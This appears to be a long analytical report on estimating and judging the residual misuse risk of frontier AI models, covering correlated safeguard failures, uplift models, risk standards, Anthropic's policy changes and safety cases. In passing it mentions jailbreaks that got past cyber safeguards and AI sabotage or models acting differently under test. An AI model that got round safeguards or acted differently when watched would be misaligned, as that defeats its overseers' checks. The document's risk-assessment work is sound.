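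Clymer and colleagues advise setting the fixed number of requests, Q, at an upper bound. This is conservative in the patching test, because red-teamers get more answers from each jailbreak before the patch arrives. In the formula, a higher Q makes the estimate less conservative, because attackers who need more answers lose more time to the safeguards. If each request takes a day to get past the safeguards, an attacker who needs three answers for a day's progress loses three days, while one who needs a single answer loses one. An assessor should therefore use a high number in the patching test and a low one in the formula.

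Making every assumption conservative can also overstate the risk. If an assessor doubles the number of attempts, the damage, the chance of success and the share of patient attackers, the estimate can rise 16-fold. Clymer and colleagues worry that such an assessment would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. A single explicit allowance at the end is better because readers can see how much of the total comes from caution.

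### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often describe their safeguards as layers. Multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate the share of attempts that get past all of them assumes that the layers fail independently. Under that assumption, if each of three layers lets through 10% of attempts, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get past all three.

This calculation badly underestimates the risk when one cause disables several layers, as a single setting did on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Suppose such a fault disables all three layers for 2% of attempts. The share that gets through is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the first figure. Strengthening any one layer would hardly help, because the shared fault accounts for nearly all the risk.

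Layers can also fail together when each one is working as designed, because an attacker who is good at getting past one is often good at getting past the others. Suppose there are three layers, and 90% of attackers are unskilled and get past any given layer 2% of the time, while the other 10% are skilled and get past it 82% of the time. Each layer lets through 10% of attempts, but 5.5% of attempts get past all three, almost all of them by skilled attackers.

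The correct method is to multiply conditional probabilities, each being the chance that an attempt gets past a layer given that it got past the previous ones. In this example, 10% of attempts get past the first layer, 67.6% of those get past the second, and 81.6% of those get past the third, so 5.5% of attempts get past all three. Murray and colleagues treat the steps of a cyberattack similarly, asking experts for the chance of completing each step given success at the one before.

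Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, report that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating how all the inputs are related is laborious, because five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs form 45.

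Having a red team attack the complete system avoids much of this work, because the results already reflect how the layers behave together against skilled people. The red team will not find a shared fault that is absent from the test system, so the calculation needs q as a separate term.

Adding up delays can involve the same mistake as multiplying failure rates. A developer that adds five hours for every account ban assumes that the tenth ban delays an attacker as long as the first. An attacker who has found a reliable way through the identity check can use it again, so the later bans may add only minutes.

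### Fault trees, Bayesian networks and expert panels

Other industries have long used more detailed methods. Jackson and colleagues trace them to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

A fault tree starts with the outcome to prevent and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. For misuse, the outcome might be that an attacker gets months of unfiltered help. This could happen through a lasting jailbreak, a coverage gap or theft of the weights, each of which the assessor would break down further. If the same software setting appears on several branches, it is a shared cause of those failures.

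An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, such as an attacker's first harmful request, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Fault trees and event trees both require someone to list the possible failures in advance. Engineers can do this fairly well for a reactor, but an AI model has far more uses and can fail in ways nobody has thought of.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. The assessor can use it to represent shared causes directly and can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. For example, a successful jailbreak of one classifier could raise the estimated chance that a similar classifier will fail. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to monitor how close an AI system is to a risk threshold.

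The main drawback of a Bayesian network is the amount of information it requires. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no inputs can need 1,024 separate probabilities. A standard network also cannot represent a loop, such as attackers adapting to a patch and the developer then adapting to them.

All of these methods need numerical estimates, and for rare events most of these come from expert judgment. In structured expert elicitation, specialists make estimates alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues asked each specialist for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. An assessor who does not trust experts to estimate exact probabilities can use broad probability bands instead, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends.

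For most developers, the uplift model is probably the best place to start, because it uses the red team's measurements directly and a reader can check every step. Adding a fault tree can help estimate q. A full Bayesian network is worth the effort only if the developer has enough evidence to fill it in.

### Results from recent studies

Murray and colleagues estimated that AI increased the expected annual damage from seven of the nine kinds of cyberattack. They based their estimates on the capabilities of the leading AI models of October 2025, which developers have since surpassed, and assumed that attackers could use the models without restriction. The estimates therefore correspond to the pre-mitigation curve, and an assessor would still have to account for the safeguards to get residual risk.

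Only one of the nine results, for ransomware attacks on small businesses, rests on human estimates of AI's effect. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for it. Nine agreed to take part, and each had to make 50 estimates per round. For the other eight results, the researchers had an AI model play five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

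In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human experts' but figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates. The simulated experts may therefore have underestimated the risk in the other eight scenarios. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to use AI models to estimate the dangers of AI models.

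In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by top-tier attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculation gave lower expected damage with AI than without it. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. The simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates had, which removed some of the very costly outcomes and lowered the average. An assessor who reported only the totals would have attributed the whole reduction to AI, when part of it came from the method.

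Righetti's estimated rise in the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker, from 0.15% to about 1%, is very uncertain. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

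The two pairs of estimates look similar, but they concern different events, since the survey was not limited to epidemics caused by lone attackers. The two pairs are also not fully independent, because the institute helped Righetti run the survey of outside reviewers.

Assessors can rarely compare such estimates with an outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, makes this comparison for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Before the trial's results came out, Parry's team asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

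| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but an assessor would still be wise to include experienced forecasters on a panel of specialists.

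Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results. When asked to imagine that a later trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%, roughly double the initial 0.3%. An assessor who multiplied the initial estimate by the hypothetical trial's fivefold uplift would get 1.5%.

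### Are such uncertain numbers worth having?

There are good reasons not to rely on these calculations. Nobody can check them against a record of AI-enabled catastrophes, because no such record exists. The absence of past attacks sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. For example, 50 years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 6%. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding detail to a calculation based on poor data can make it seem more accurate than it is. They also note that many estimates are lower bounds, because each covers only a few of the ways harm could occur.

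Models of nuclear terrorism give further reason for doubt. Righetti notes that two researchers, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage.

The worked example's result is also sensitive to its inputs. If there were 10.4 attempts a year instead of 10, the uplift would exceed 0.03 even with no protocol failure, and nobody can estimate the number of attempts that precisely. If 20% of attackers persisted for a year instead of 10%, with correspondingly fewer stopping at six months, the uplift would be 0.046. A developer that announced the AI model had passed because 0.029 is less than 0.03 would mislead its readers.

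But a verdict in words depends on the same guesses as a calculation. A developer that calls the risk "low" is implicitly making assumptions about how many people will try, how long they will persist and how often the safeguards will fail. Readers cannot challenge those assumptions unless the developer states them. When Anthropic changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", outsiders could not tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or increased tenfold.

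People can also use the same word for risks they estimate very differently. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%. People at either end of that range might both have called the risk low, although their estimates differed by a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Some of the narrowing may have been conformity, but respondents who had only exchanged words like "low" would not have known how much they disagreed.

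Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong. If assessors predict that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the damage stays flat, they know their estimate needs correcting. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" could be defended after almost any outcome. This argument is strongest for common crimes such as ransomware, for which there is new data every year, and much weaker for events as rare as pandemics.

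On balance, developers should publish the numbers but be careful how they use them. Comparisons are usually more reliable than totals because errors in shared inputs cancel out. In the worked example, the safeguards remove 61% of the added risk whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000, and however much damage each success causes. For a similar reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models with different structures. If the same safeguard comes out as the most valuable in all of them, that result is useful even when their estimates of total damage differ.

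Deciding whether the total is below a limit requires more caution. The assessor should use the upper part of the range and state how far each uncertain input would have to move to change the answer, so that a reader who doubts an input knows which evidence to ask for. In the worked example, the assessor would report that the AI model exceeds the limit if more than 2.2% of attempts meet no working safeguard, or if there are more than about 10.3 attempts a year.

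## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

To decide whether to release a model, the developer needs a standard of acceptable risk as well as an estimate of the residual risk. The choice of standard can change the decision even when everyone accepts the estimate. In the worked example, if 10% of attempts meet no working safeguard, the AI model adds 0.0336 successful attacks a year. This exceeds the developer's limit of 0.03, but other standards would allow the release.

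| Standard | What the assessor has to establish | Decision in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | The added risk is below a figure the developer set in advance | Do not release |
| Capability threshold | Whether the model has a listed dangerous ability and, if so, whether the required safeguards are in place | Release if the safeguards are installed |
| Comparison with other models | How much the model adds to the risk from models people can already use | Release if an equally capable model with no better protection is available |
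| Costs and benefits | The benefits to society exceed the expected harm | Depends mainly on the damage per attack |
| Unreasonable risk | The developer has taken the precautions a careful company would take | Do not release until the developer has made the cheap fixes |

### What each standard requires

A developer that uses a numerical limit should choose it before seeing the risk estimate. Otherwise, it can pick a limit that the model meets. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers also define in advance which risks they will accept. Outsiders can easily check whether an estimate is below a limit, but there is no agreed limit for AI misuse.

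With a capability threshold, the assessor does not have to guess how many attackers there are. But a developer can install every required safeguard and still leave too much risk. In the example, the classifiers could be running on all the main products while 10% of attempts bypassed them.

Weighing costs against benefits requires an estimate of the damage per attack. At $500 million each, 0.0336 attacks a year cause $16.8 million of expected damage, which the benefits of a popular model could easily exceed. But Anthropic, in a passage that Zvi quotes, says that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages, which implies that the event would cause tens of trillions. At $20 trillion per attack, the same model would cause $672 billion of expected damage a year, which few products could justify.

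Choosing how strict to make the safeguards involves a similar trade-off. In discussing its biology filters, Anthropic notes that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A filter that blocked all questions about venom toxins would hinder drug researchers as well as poisoners.

The final version of SB 1047 used the legal idea of unreasonable risk, which focuses on the precautions a developer did not take. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test associated with a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. In the example, cutting the share of unprotected attempts from 10% to 2% would lower the added risk from 0.0336 to 0.0299. At $500 million per attack, this would prevent about $1.8 million of expected damage a year. If regular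 checks of every access route cost $200,000 a year, a developer would struggle to defend skipping them, even if the total had been under 0.03 all along.

### Marginal and absolute risk

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assesses both the marginal and the absolute risk from each threat. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. It may be lower than the real industry-wide risk if other companies protect their models badly.

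Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, also uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk remaining after the company's own safeguards, so readers need to check which meaning applies to a rating.

The argument for deciding by marginal risk is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can use an equivalent one. In the worked example, if a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers succeed 0.091 times a year whether or not the developer releases its own, better protected model. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, that this collective action problem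 is real.

A limit on the marginal risk of each release can let the total risk grow, because every developer can argue that its own model adds little to the existing risk. If five companies in turn release slightly more capable models, each adding 0.02 successful attacks a year to the risk from the models before it, every release is within a marginal limit of 0.03, but together they add 0.1. A limit of 0.03 on the total added risk would have stopped the second release.

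Under a marginal standard, a developer could also remove all its safeguards without adding to the risk once a rival has released an unprotected equivalent. If the rival later added safeguards, the developer's unprotected model would become the easiest one to misuse, so a decision based on marginal risk has to be reviewed whenever competitors change their safeguards.

The argument for marginal risk also assumes that competitors would act the same way whatever the developer does. Zvi disputes this in Anthropic's case. He argues that other companies copy its models' abilities through distillation and use Claude in their own development, that its commercial success attracts investment to the field, and that rivals push harder when they are behind. If he is right, Anthropic's own releases contribute to some of the risk it would attribute to other developers.

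Williams and Freund are concerned that a company allowed to relax its safeguards whenever its marginal risk is small has an incentive to argue that the risk is small.

The argument that a model adds little marginal risk because an equivalent model is already available is most persuasive when the equivalent's weights have been openly released, since nobody can withdraw them. It is less persuasive when the equivalent is a hosted model, because its developer could soon fix it. Either way, the argument is not a good reason to drop a safeguard that imposes little burden, since the comparison may be wrong and the other model's protections may improve.

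### Anthropic's change of rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. According to Williams and Freund, however, the policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

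In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the implied promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that the strongest safeguards it had planned might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic also cites a political climate hostile to regulation.

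Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept the promise but used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not follow. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the public, and they do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptable while defending the release. Zvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

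The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since 8 July 2026 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Anthropic must assess the risk that remains for each threat, reach an overall judgement and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

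If Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is lower, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', say how the comparison affected its judgement, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument about marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These checks are useful because the argument is easy to abuse, but everyone who votes is part of Anthropic's own governance.

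Anthropic still promises to delay development or release if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. Neither would cover a model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

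### The societal cost-benefit test

In February, Anthropic judged the risk from each of its priority threats to be low, so it did not need the marginal argument. It concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test, by keeping our company in position" to carry out potentially beneficial activities, such as making safety practices practical for others to adopt and informing the world about AI.

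These benefits mostly come from Anthropic's position as a leading company, so they could justify almost any release that helps it keep that position. An assessor deciding about one model needs to ask what society would lose if the company released it three months later or with a stricter filter. That loss could easily be small even if the broader benefits are large.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in August. Zvi sees some merit in the benefits it listed, including its support for safety legislation and its cautious handling of one powerful model, but he points out that the company cannot be objective about its own value. This objection applies to any developer's cost-benefit test, but less to a numerical limit, because the developer can set the limit before it knows what a particular release is worth.

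### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Astra release

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An assessor using SB 1047's figure of $500 million for cyberattacks would therefore have to consider many attacks too small to count under OpenAI's definition.

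Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for several dangers. When a model reaches one, a company governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Both this framework and OpenAI's consider competitors. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind presents some of its measures as recommendations for the industry because they achieve much less if only one company adopts them.

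In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber capabilities and released it with the strongest cyber functions restricted. According to Axios, OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's argument for release thus relied on controlling who could use the most dangerous functions.

That approach is sensible, but restricting access is enough only if the restrictions hold. The public version has to withstand skilled attackers, and AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours. An assessor would want to know how long this takes against Astra's final safeguards, along with separate estimates for misuse by the approved testers and for theft of the weights. OpenAI's Critical label shows that it took the capability seriously, but is not evidence that the safeguards are strong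 enough.

Whether the risk is acceptable again depends on the standard used. The argument that attackers already have an equivalent is weak for Astra, because it is OpenAI's first model at this level. A cost-benefit test could favour limited access, since defenders can use the same skills to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Anthropic had also restricted access to its powerful Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations.

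Anthropic's policy would not have produced a Critical rating, because it has no threshold for cyber misuse. Williams and Freund report that the February rewrite removed the policy's references to cyber operations without explanation. Two companies can therefore have quite different duties under their own rules even if their models are similarly dangerous.

### Changing a threshold as models approach it

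On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It presented the old and new wording side by side when it released Claude Opus 4.8.

| Element | Old threshold | New threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps attackers | Can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise, through the whole process | Harder to cross |
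| Attackers | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Unclear |
| Potential damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |

The new threshold compares the model with a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that saved experts months of work without replacing such a specialist could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. But the revision also lowered the bar for damage, which made that part of the test stricter.

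Anthropic calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant and says its purpose was to "better track the threat model of concern". It also says that its earlier arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would work for the new one. But that does not address the main worry, which is that a model could cross the old threshold and not the new one.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the revised threshold, although the model might give well-resourced attackers significant help. It may have crossed the old threshold, which also covered significant help, but this is uncertain because the old threshold applied only to help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

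Zvi considers it reasonable to take a model substituting for scarce expertise as the main scenario, but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. He also objects to the timing of such changes, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to relax the rules. He would let a company relax its rules on good evidence, but thinks the evidence should be much stronger when a decision is pending. He also thinks companies should sometimes honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it is harmless.

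A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the February rewrite takes a more permissive view. Its author wants people to judge changes on their merits, without a strong presumption either way. The author argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general.

Some revisions improve a threshold, and a company that could never correct a badly written rule would probably write only vague ones. But outsiders can't easily judge a revision when the company that benefits from it also has most of the evidence. A developer could reduce suspicion that the change is self-serving by assessing its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

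In this case, the practical effect on safeguards may have been small. Crossing the threshold would have committed Anthropic to cover more kinds of request with protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, and Zvi reports that it imposed very broad biology classifiers anyway. There is a larger gap between this commitment and Anthropic's advice to the industry. For models past the same threshold, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past, with security roughly at RAND's second-highest level. Declaring that the threshold had been crossed would have drawn attention to any shortfall from that advice.

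### Safety margins and uncertainty

A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between its estimate and the point where it would have to act. It allows for errors in the estimate and for improvements before the next assessment. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin large enough that a model would still be below a dangerous threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods.

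Anthropic found that its tests could not support such a precise margin. In 2024 it admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin, and that it had relied on rough predictions. It then replaced the precise margin with informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's capabilities. An informal margin is more honest than a falsely precise one, but it is easier to shrink when a release is due. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, with alert levels intended to flag a model before it reaches a critical capability.

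If the risk limit is a number, the central estimate should fall below it by a margin that depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the limit is 0.03 and the true risk could plausibly be twice the central estimate. The central estimate then has to be 0.015 or lower to keep the whole range within the limit. If better testing reduced that factor from 2 to 1.4, a central estimate of 0.021 would be low enough. The margin therefore rewards a developer for learning more about its risks. Without it, the developer would benefit from ignoring the uncertainty.

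Uncertainty also matters when the standard is expected harm, because the high end of a wide range contributes most of the average. Zvi reports Anthropic's August estimates for novel weapons: a 1–10% chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. About ten such actors would produce the overall range he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

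The logarithmic midpoint of the overall range is 1 in 1,000, but an assessor who thinks the two ends are equally likely should use their average, about 1 in 100. Zvi thinks even the top of the range is too low.

Capability thresholds raise the same problem when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Slower studies have not settled the matter. Anthropic applies the stricter safeguards in such cases, as it did with Opus 4, but it found that its uncertainty weakened its case when it tried to persuade other companies and governments to act.

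The developer should also be more cautious when it cannot reverse the decision. If it hosts the model, it can start with a few vetted users, measure how well the safeguards work, and withdraw access if they fail. It cannot recall published weights, so before publishing them it should require even the upper end of the estimated risk to be within the limit.

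## Writing the assessment and keeping it current

After deciding whether to release a model, a developer has to write down how it reached the decision, in enough detail for someone who wasn't involved to find any mistakes. It then has to keep the document current, because models, safeguards and attackers can all change within weeks.

### What a complete assessment contains

The parts below follow the order of the work.

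| Part | What the developer writes | What a reader should be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and models | Every model and variant, including internal ones, and the last date the evidence covers | Whether a model is missing |
| Threats | The harms and attackers it considered, and why it left others out | Whether each omission has a reason |
| Capability evidence | Tests of the pre-mitigation model, with dates and sample sizes | Which model each result comes from |
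| Safeguards | What each one does, and how much effort testers needed to get past them | Whether the tested version matches the released one |
| Coverage | Every route to the model, and the safeguards that run on it | When someone last tested each route |
| Residual risk | The estimate, its range and its inputs | Whether the inputs produce the stated figure |
| Decision | The standard of acceptable risk, and when the developer chose it | Whether the estimate meets the standard |
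| Known weaknesses | What could make the conclusion wrong, and by how much | Whether the range allows for each weakness |
| Events that force a revision | Specific events, with deadlines | Whether any of them has already happened |
| Responsible officer | The name of the person who accepts the conclusion | Whether that person could have stopped the release |

A reader may still need several documents to find all of this. Anthropic's Risk Reports have no chapter on cyber misuse, but Anthropic (2026) says that its separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces that risk. The reader also needs an estimate of the current risk, which a description of the method doesn't provide.

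An assessment should contain enough evidence to support its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. Most readers cannot run such tests, so they depend on what the developer writes down.

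### The safety case

A safety case starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a broad claim that an AI system cannot help cyberattackers, which nobody can prove directly. A narrower claim, which anyone with the results can check, is that the system scored no higher than an apprentice on a set of tasks about finding software flaws. The developer also has to show that the tasks resemble real attacks, so that the narrower claim supports the broad one.

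Clymer and colleagues wrote a safety case for their hypothetical developer. This is a shortened version, with the support for each claim in brackets:

- The AI model does not raise the risk above the limit.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one known pathway. (Expert judgement of capability tests)
  - With the safeguards and response policies in place, it does not do so along that pathway.
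    - The developer corrects problems within a month of identifying them. (Company policy)
    - The tests give a cautious estimate of the risk over the next month.
      - The test requests represent what attackers would ask. (**Expert judgement alone**)
      - The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the released ones. (Comparison of the two, and expert judgement)
      - Red-teamers are more skilled than novices, and have enough resources and motivation. (Hiring, pay and access rules)
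      - The model behaves the same way in tests as with customers. (Published research and reasoning)
      - The estimated delay from account bans is cautious. (A separate red team, and expert judgement)
      - The uplift model's assumptions and inputs are cautious. (**Expert judgement alone**)
      - The simulation of a sudden failure is cautious. (**Expert judgement alone**)
    - The estimate for the next month is below the limit. (The definition of the limit)
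  - The safeguards stay in place. (Company policy, and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them)

Three of these claims are supported only by expert opinion, and a fourth depends on how experts interpret the capability tests. If each of the four had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be about 66%. One false claim would not necessarily put the risk over the limit, since the developer may have been too cautious elsewhere. But a reader should be less confident in the overall claim that the risk is within the limit than in any one of the claims it depends on.

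The claim that the estimate is below the limit is also only partly supported. A definition can establish the limit, but a real developer would have to add its calculated estimate and the range around it.

The layout can hide an omission near the top. If the developer has overlooked a second pathway to harm, the conclusion can be false even if every claim about the first pathway is true. The claim that the safeguards stay in place is also fragile, because it rests mostly on the company's promises. The missing classifiers on Anthropic's feedback platforms would have made that claim false without changing any red-team results.

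Goemans and colleagues recommend adding "defeaters", explicit reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. They also point out that splitting the risk by type assumes that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one, an assumption that needs its own evidence.

### The Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Reports start from a list of threats. The February report has a chapter on each of four: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Each chapter describes the threat, the relevant models, what those models can do, and how the company limits the danger. It then rates the risk, sets out plans, and compares the situation with Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. A final chapter weighs the risks against the benefits of the company's work. In later reports, this chapter is also meant to review key decisions made since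 the previous report.

A recurring report suits a company with many models because it covers all of them, including those that only staff use, and lets readers compare ratings from one report to the next.

Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and share it with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Zvi, the reports cover events up to a month before publication. If the next one takes six months, readers could by then be relying on seven-month-old evidence.

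A long prose chapter can make it hard to tell which evidence a rating depends on. Zvi complains that the 186-page August report concedes versions of his objections at several points and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. In a safety case, an objection would apply to a particular claim, and a reader could trace which other claims it weakened.

The August chapter on misaligned models partly solves this problem by numbering its claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the others would fail if it were false. The material on weapons is less formal. A developer assessing misuse could combine the two forms by keeping the list of threats and giving each one a chapter with a short claim tree.

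### Stating a weakness so that someone can test it

According to Anthropic's February report, one goal of its ASL-3 protections is to keep models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The sentence does not identify the attackers it excludes, so even a successful theft would not prove it false.

A more useful version might read as follows (the details are invented):

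> In May 2026, five outside specialists with an ordinary employee's login tried for six weeks to copy the weights of our most capable model and failed. We have not tested our protection against state intelligence services or against employees who can approve access to the weights. Our risk estimate assumes that both could succeed. We will withdraw this claim if a later team with the same access and time copies the weights.

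A reader can ask for the test report and check whether the risk estimate includes theft by states. The developer has also named a result that would show it was wrong.

Readers need to know how much an uncertainty matters, as well as why it exists. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that experts disagree about the importance of hands-on laboratory skill. A developer could also calculate the risk twice, once assuming the need for this skill is a serious obstacle and once assuming it isn't. The disagreement matters less if both calculations lead to the same decision. If they don't, the developer should say so next to the decision.

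### Redaction

Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of how a company vets users for exemptions would show an impostor what to fake. Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from a pilot risk report because publishing it would either increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives training methods and the identities of organisations the company works with as examples of sensitive details.

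Anthropic removed details about its exemptions, its bug bounty and its searches for jailbreaks on hidden parts of the internet from the February report, citing public safety. Footnotes mark these removals, but outsiders cannot judge whether the vetting would stop a careful impostor. Anthropic also removed both the title and the text of an appendix, so readers cannot tell from the contents list what subject it covers.

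Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason than public safety for leaving out text that supports a claim that the model is safe, because the company benefits from both the secrecy and the claim.

A good summary of removed material can give the result of a check without revealing the method. For example, a developer that removes two pages about how it vets applicants could replace them with a statement that an outside firm submitted 20 false applications and the company approved one. It should also say which claims depend on the missing pages and who outside the company has read them. Readers would then know that the vetting is good but imperfect, without the summary giving an impostor much help.

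Someone still has to compare the summary with the original. METR, which had seen some of Anthropic's non-public material, found the miscounted survey answer in a summary that other readers probably could not have checked. Anthropic then planned changes to the chapter, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no remaining problem with how the company presented the evidence. For the 2025 pilot, METR and an internal review team could read all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

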